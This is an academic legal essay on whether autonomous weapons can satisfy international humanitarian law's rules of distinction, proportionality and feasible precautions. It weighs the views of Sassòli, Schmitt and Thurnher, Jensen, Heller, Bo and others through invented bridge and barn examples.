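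Sassòli can accept this, since he too thinks that IHL addresses only human beings. His demands on perception apply mainly where a weapon may meet people whom the law protects, and Wood's argument is more contentious in those situations. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside, including between five and ten civilians. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their combat dress and kill them, but it would also kill three to five civilians because it would mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that using the drone does not breach distinction, because the target is the command centre and the drone is only a means of attacking it. He adds that the attacker would even be obliged to choose the drone over the bomb, because it would kill fewer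 civilians.

His comparison of the deaths is persuasive, but the conclusion about distinction depends on what counts as an attack. In the ICRC's view, a weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a specific person or object. If so, the drone's user launches several attacks on civilians, and expects to, which is different from killing them with a blast meant for the building. If there is only one attack, as Wood thinks, the civilians are incidental losses. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not explain how to count them, and the ICRC acknowledges that views differ.

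### Military advantage

Better sensors would ease many of these problems, but they would not solve the one Sassòli considered most serious, which is assessing military advantage. Both distinction and proportionality depend on this assessment, because military advantage helps determine whether an object is a military objective and how much civilian harm an attack on it may lawfully cause. A weapon applying these rules needs current information about the advantage, which depends partly on the commander's plans, and its cameras cannot detect those plans.

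Sassòli could imagine a robot sensing the information it needs to evaluate the risk to civilians, and even making the evaluation if States adopted objective formulas. Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that a machine could do this half of the proportionality test with an analysis similar to the one the American military already uses. That analysis estimates civilian casualties from a weapon's precision and blast, the attack tactics, the probability that civilians are present and the construction of nearby buildings. The ICRC is less sure, because users who do not know where and when a weapon will strike have trouble forecasting whom it will harm. Users must also count foreseeable indirect effects, however distant.

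Sassòli writes that the military advantage "constantly changes" with the commander's plans and both sides' operations. Even a perfectly programmed machine could therefore not apply proportionality unless commanders constantly updated it about them. He calls this the most serious IHL argument against even the theoretical possibility of weapons that remain fully autonomous over considerable periods.

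Sassòli makes an exception for attacks from which the attacker can expect no effects on civilians, or clearly negligible ones, because the military advantage then has almost no harm to outweigh. But the exception helps only with proportionality. He says in the abstract of his article that the weapon also needs updates to determine what is a military objective. Even an empty bridge is a civilian object if destroying it would bring no military advantage. The exception works best for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, whose contribution to the enemy's effort, the ICRC observes, varies little. A hotel that temporarily houses troops, or a civilian vehicle that takes soldiers to the front, is a military objective only while that use lasts.

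### A bridge at 09:00 and 13:00

In an invented example, a commander is about to assault a town at 09:00, and enemy reinforcements can reach it only over one bridge. She expects that destroying the bridge would kill four civilians in the houses below, and judges that keeping the reinforcements out would justify up to six civilian deaths. She launches a weapon that will patrol this stretch of river and destroy any bridge strong enough for tanks if it estimates no more than six civilian deaths. Smoke hides the bridge all morning. At noon she calls off the assault and moves her troops to another valley. The reinforcements turn to follow them, and neither side has any further use for the bridge. Nobody updates the weapon. When the smoke clears at 13:00, the weapon recognises the bridge, correctly estimates four deaths, and fires because that is within its limit.

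The weapon perceived everything correctly, but the attack still violates both distinction and proportionality. The bridge no longer contributes to the enemy's operations and destroying it offers no military advantage, so it is a civilian object protected by the rule of distinction. The attack is also disproportionate because, as Schmitt and Thurnher point out, any strike that harms civilians without military advantage violates proportionality. If a few enemy supply trucks still used the bridge at 13:00, it might remain a military objective. The attack might then violate only proportionality, since four deaths would very probably be excessive for such a small advantage.

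Sassòli counts it as a strength that a robot can wait until it is sure of the target. But the example also shows that while the robot waits, its information about the military advantage goes out of date, even if it gets a better view of the target.

A year before Sassòli's article, Schmitt and Thurnher had considered how to program military advantage. Someone would decide how many civilian deaths would generally be proportionate for each type of target, and set that number as the maximum. Because advantage depends on context, the maximum would have to be either very conservative or adjustable. They thought one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity war. If at some stage destroying a tank did not justify even one death, the commander would not use the weapon. On other weapons, operators could adjust the maximum before launch, or remotely while the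 weapon was searching for targets. Later versions might adjust the maximum themselves, raising it when they found tanks massed together and taking account of whether a tank was heading towards the front or away from it.

A conservative maximum works fairly well for tanks, because destroying one is nearly always worth something. It would not have saved the bridge, because even a limit of zero deaths would have allowed the weapon to destroy it once the houses were empty, although the bridge was by then a civilian object. Self-adjustment would have helped only with what the weapon could observe. The weapon might have detected the reinforcements turning away, but it could not have determined whether the commander had cancelled the assault or postponed it until evening. The task is harder still if, as some States maintain, the advantage must be assessed for the attack as a whole, since a bridge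 may then matter as part of a deception elsewhere.

A time limit would have been simpler. The ICRC says that users must account for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. If the commander could foresee that her plan might change by noon, she could have set the weapon's permission to attack to expire at ten. The length of a "considerable period" would depend on the target and the pace of the fighting. An incoming missile is a target whenever it appears, but a bridge near a moving front may have military value for only an hour.

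### Whether updating restores human control

Whether a weapon is still autonomous after an update depends partly on what the update contains. If headquarters tells the weapon that bridges on a river are no longer targets, the weapon still selects what it strikes within the new parameters. If headquarters orders it to destroy one particular bridge now, a person has selected the target. Constant updates to the parameters let people control the conditions of attack without deciding on each strike, but a weapon that needs new parameters every half-hour is autonomous only between updates.

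Schmitt and Thurnher describe the same arrangement from the human side. They wrote that, for the immediate future, people would still make the proportionality decision by launching the weapon into a particular environment, programming it or revising its criteria remotely, and would remain fully responsible. This might not satisfy Christof Heyns, who told the ICRC meeting that States must ensure meaningful human control over each attack. It would depend on whether each strike counts as a separate attack.

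Headquarters software could also send the updates automatically, using digital orders and maps, without anyone reconsidering the weapon's targets. This could meet Sassòli's demand, because he wants planners to make sure the weapon has the information it needs and does not require them to send each message themselves. But an order calling off an assault seldom lists every bridge and road that has lost its value as a result. A person or a program has to work that out, and if a program does, the planners must have set its criteria.

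Needing constant updates is also a military disadvantage, because the weapon then depends on communications that enemies can jam or hack. Schmitt and Thurnher expect armies to want autonomous weapons partly because remotely controlled ones have this weakness. A weapon that lost contact could stop attacking, or it could attack only objects that are military by nature and only in places without civilians, two restrictions that the ICRC wants in a treaty. With those restrictions, it would still be useful against warships and missiles, but not against bridges.

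## Feasible precautions and the comparison with a human soldier

Article 57 requires attackers to do what is feasible to check their targets and spare civilians. In his summary for the 2014 ICRC meeting, Sassòli says that when a machine carries out the attack, feasibility means what would be feasible for the people using the machine, not for the machine itself. The distinction matters because the weapon and the people who sent it can do very different things.

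### A barn and a surveillance drone

In an invented example, an army believes that the enemy is hiding supply trucks in barns around a village. It launches an autonomous weapon to destroy any barn that military trucks enter. The weapon can recognise the trucks but cannot see through a roof. It detects two trucks entering a barn and destroys the barn, killing thirty villagers sheltering inside. The army had an idle surveillance drone twenty minutes away. If its crew had watched the barn that morning, they would have seen families carrying bedding through the door.

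On Sassòli's reading, the attack does not satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions, because the users could have sent the drone first. It would satisfy the duty if feasibility depended only on what the weapon itself could do, since the weapon used every sensor it had. Under his reading, the result might be different if the army's only drone had been watching a river crossing where its troops were under fire, because diverting it might not have been feasible.

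This reading follows almost directly from Sassòli's premise that IHL binds only human beings, because a machine has no duties for feasibility to limit.

The same reading can add to an army's duties. Sassòli notes that an autonomous weapon may make some precautions feasible that a soldier could not take. A guard would probably shoot a soldier who tried to look inside the barn, but a small autonomous weapon might hover at the door and look in. Eric Talbot Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes the lawyer Masahiro Kurosaki as saying that the law cannot strictly demand that soldiers sacrifice their lives to protect civilians, but that an army can risk a machine. Article 57 may therefore require an army that has such a weapon to use it to look inside the barn.

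It is less clear which human beings count. Suppose the company commander who launched the weapon had asked her brigade for the drone and got no answer. Checking the barn was feasible for the brigade but not for her, and Sassòli's phrase "using the machine" could describe either of them. The abstract of his 2014 article lists feasibility among the matters on which States must agree and says it "must be redefined" for these attacks. He presumably did not think existing law settled every such case.

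### Planners far from the attack

Sassòli allows "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to be far away, as long as the weapon stays within the parameters they set and has the information to apply them. In the barn example, the weapon stayed within the planners' parameters, but they gave it no way to determine whether anyone was inside. It therefore could not have applied a limit on civilian deaths even if they had set one.

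Negotiators argued over the same words in the 1970s. Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, recounts that the Swiss delegation found the words ambiguous and feared they would burden junior officers. Switzerland said it would read them as applying only to the high command. According to the Red Cross commentary, a very large majority wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat, where even low-ranking officers may have to decide the fate of civilians.

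This history supports Sassòli's position, since both sides expected people well away from the fighting to bear some of the duties. Jensen adds an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot bombs a position in weather too poor to see it. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot gathers no intelligence and makes no legal analysis, and such attacks are routine. But people at headquarters had examined that particular target, whereas an autonomous weapon finds its own. The example therefore shows that the decision can lawfully be made at a distance from the strike, but it gives weaker support for letting planners approve a whole class of targets.

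Jensen also counts people in research, production and weapons review among those responsible under Article 57, and concludes that no accountability gap remains. The negotiating record he cites doesn't support so broad a reading, because the delegates were arguing about which officers should be responsible. An engineer who tests a weapon carelessly may well be at fault, but calling that a breach of Article 57 would require something like the agreement on peacetime conduct that Sassòli asks States to reach.

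### Calling off an attack

Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful. The clause does not specify to whom this must become apparent, and an autonomous weapon may operate with nobody watching. If only human observations counted, an army could escape the duty by leaving the weapon unsupervised. Sassòli calls the issue "particularly tricky" and concludes that builders must make the weapon as good as a human at perceiving changes in its environment.

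He does not say whether this human being is a soldier on the ground or a pilot overhead, who would perceive much less. Attackers also cannot stop every weapon after launch. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, whom Jensen quotes, point out that since at least the catapult, people have used projectiles they could not recall. But a shell lands soon after firing, while the Israeli Harpy NG, which hunts for radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Much can change on the ground in that time, so the duty matters far more for such weapons.

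Jensen agrees that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence from outside or from its own sensors. He treats this partly as a design requirement that States would test in their legal reviews of new weapons. Sassòli asks for more than this, since a weapon that stops reliably on command might still fail to detect a school bus parking next to its target.

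Sassòli adds that a weapon may have to indicate that it cannot execute an attack, for example because a human should do it instead. Designers could use test results to program when it does this. If a weapon mistakes farm tools for rifles more often than soldiers do in fog, it could hold fire whenever it detects fog and alert its operators. Unless someone receives the alert and can take over, the weapon can only abandon the attack. Sassòli also wants States to protect the weapons from tampering, and expects them to do so in their own interest, since an enemy might turn the weapons on them and their civilians.

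### As good as the average soldier

Designers need a benchmark for deciding when a weapon should refrain from attacking, and Sassòli chooses the average soldier. He accepts a "consolidated assessment", in which a weapon's advantages can offset its disadvantages, but he wants one made for every attack, against parameters fixed beforehand.

In an invented example, average soldiers wrongly shoot twelve civilians and eight surrendering people in a thousand simulated encounters, while a weapon wrongly shoots four civilians and eleven surrendering people. The weapon makes fewer errors overall, fifteen to the soldiers' twenty. But it would probably do worse than soldiers in an attack on a surrounded position where the army expects many surrenders and no civilians, so Sassòli's test would rule it out for that attack.

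Assessing every attack separately therefore makes the test much stricter. It also takes more work, because the army needs separate figures for night and day, for towns and open country, and for soldiers and machines. Sassòli does not say in his summary whether strength under one rule can offset weakness under another. Sparing civilians elsewhere does not help a man who is shot while surrendering. Sassòli demands that weapons be able to sense surrender before anyone deploys them, which suggests that he would set at least some minimum standard.

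Sassòli explains why he thinks machines might meet the standard set by a human soldier. He had seen human beings commit many violations in armed conflicts and had never seen a robot commit an atrocity, though he admits that no robots were present. A robot cannot hate or fear, and it does not get tired or hungry. It can also wait in situations where soldiers often kill to save their own lives. He writes that only human beings can deliberately break the rules they were told to follow. He also thinks it more reasonable to expect compliance from an engineer in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier in battle.

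The comparison with the engineer is less reassuring than it looks because an engineer's mistake is repeated in every copy of the weapon, whereas a frightened soldier's mistake usually affects one fight.

The ICRC (2014) summary of the expert meeting records the view that remotely operated weapons, under direct human control, could provide many of the same advantages as autonomous ones. An operator in a distant control room has no reason to fear for her life, and she can hold fire as long as a robot can. But she can still hate the enemy, get tired or disobey orders, and she needs a working communications link. She also processes information more slowly than a machine, which Sassòli thinks will matter more as weapons get faster.

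So the reply removes perhaps half of the advantage, but it is stronger as a legal point. Sassòli argues that most objections of principle to autonomous weapons fail once one compares the weapons with the alternatives. A remotely operated drone is one such alternative, and Article 57 requires attackers to choose means that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If an army could feasibly use the drone and expects it to kill fewer civilians for the same result, it does not matter that the autonomous weapon would have outperformed an infantryman.

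### Whether matching a soldier is enough

Christof Heyns told the same ICRC meeting that machines would have to do at least marginally better than humans, because Article 57 requires attackers to minimise civilian casualties. In practice he expected "significantly higher" standards. He argued that the law already holds medical specialists, and apparently technology in general, to higher standards. He expected outrage when machines killed civilians, and he thought that, given their effect on human dignity, there had to be very good reasons for using them.

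The prediction of public outrage is about politics, and it is probably right. A robotics specialist at the meeting also said that people forgive machines less readily than themselves. The argument from Article 57 concerns existing law, but it does not quite show that a machine must outperform a soldier. If the two would cause equal harm, choosing either minimises it. Article 57 does require comparing the machine with every option the attacker could feasibly use, and the average soldier is only one of them. Jensen is far more favourable to autonomous weapons than Heyns, but he also sets a demanding standard. He wants the "best application possible" of the law rather than the best application humanly possible.

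Marco Sassòli's benchmark is close to the one Kevin Jon Heller defends in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the essay that closed a 2025 exchange in the *Harvard National Security Journal* about his 2023 article there. Heller calls compliance "strictly relational", meaning that a State may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers. He usefully adds to Sassòli's test that the State has to show this. Heller thinks machines may well outperform soldiers in the air and at sea in the near future, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

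Schwarz and Renic, who both study the ethics of war, object that Heller compares real, flawed soldiers with an idealised machine. They trace one of his figures, a nearly 95% success rate in detecting weapons, to a promotional video for a product meant to find concealed guns in shopping malls and hotels. This is a fair criticism of his evidence, but it weakens his test less, because the test forbids the use of machines that perform worse than soldiers. Schwarz and Renic also doubt that such comparisons are productive, since IHL developed around human agency and a machine cannot understand what killing means. Heller asks what moral objection would remain if the machines killed fewer civilians. Schwarz and Renic might answer that responsibility for a death matters as well as the number of deaths, but this is an argument about who may kill, which a comparison with soldiers cannot settle.

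Marta Bo (2025) raises a more awkward problem for Sassòli in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. She asks how anyone can compare machine errors with human errors when statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and armies keep so much secret. States have also not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon indiscriminate. Heller points to psychological studies of decisions under stress and to figures on how accurately soldiers shoot. These help, but hit rates do not measure how often soldiers aimed at the wrong person. His argument about testing is stronger. Critics say that no test can reproduce a battlefield, and he replies that training cannot either, because soldiers cannot experience a realistic fear of death in an exercise. Sassòli's test still needs a figure for the average soldier in a given kind of attack, which nobody seems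 to have.

Bo also thinks it is wrong to compare humans with machines, because armed forces mostly combine the two. People label the training data and approve the targets, and software shapes what those people see, so an error may have several sources. Armies can still use the benchmark if they compare whole attacks, those by the weapon and its operators with those by soldiers using their usual equipment. But that makes it harder to tell what the machine itself contributed.

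### Whether precaution requires an operator

Jensen goes through Article 57 clause by clause and finds no requirement of human judgment. He concludes that the clauses prescribe an analysis, which a machine might one day carry out as well as a person. He also points out that States disagree. Greece and Germany maintain that the law requires some human control, while Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually. Jensen argues that without a consensus, nobody can claim that a prohibition already exists. His reading of the text is convincing, and it directly addresses Peter Asaro's claim of an implicit duty of moral reasoning.

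Daniele Amoroso reaches a different result from the same article without finding any such duty in it. Attackers must do everything feasible to identify targets correctly, so if human involvement makes targeting more accurate, they must involve humans. Amoroso thinks it does, because people and machines make different mistakes and each can catch some of the other's. AI systems can misread a context or be misled by manipulated images that would not mislead a person, while people make errors from stress and fatigue that a machine does not.

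Jensen could accept this reasoning and dispute only the facts, which vary from one weapon to another. Amoroso himself accepts that detailed oversight of every shot would be too dangerous in missile defence, where systems such as Israel's Iron Dome must react very quickly. Elsewhere an operator may add little. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that staff using Project Maven, an American targeting system, could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Amoroso therefore wants operators trained to keep their critical judgment, and interfaces that let them understand what the system is doing.

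Sassòli goes further and writes that IHL requires human oversight in every scenario, at minimum as a fail-safe that can block the weapon. This is hard to reconcile with his point that precautions depend on feasibility, since there may be missions on which no link to an operator can work. His reading of feasibility narrows this exception considerably, because an army that could have fitted a working link or sent a different weapon cannot excuse itself by saying that the weapon it launched had no link.

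Sassòli's two standards can therefore give different answers. Suppose the weapon that makes fifteen errors where soldiers make twenty would make only nine with an operator supervising it. The weapon does at least as well as the average soldier without her, but the duty of precaution still requires her supervision if it is feasible. If tests showed instead that tired or overtrusting operators raised the number of errors to eighteen, the same duty would count against involving them in each strike decision.
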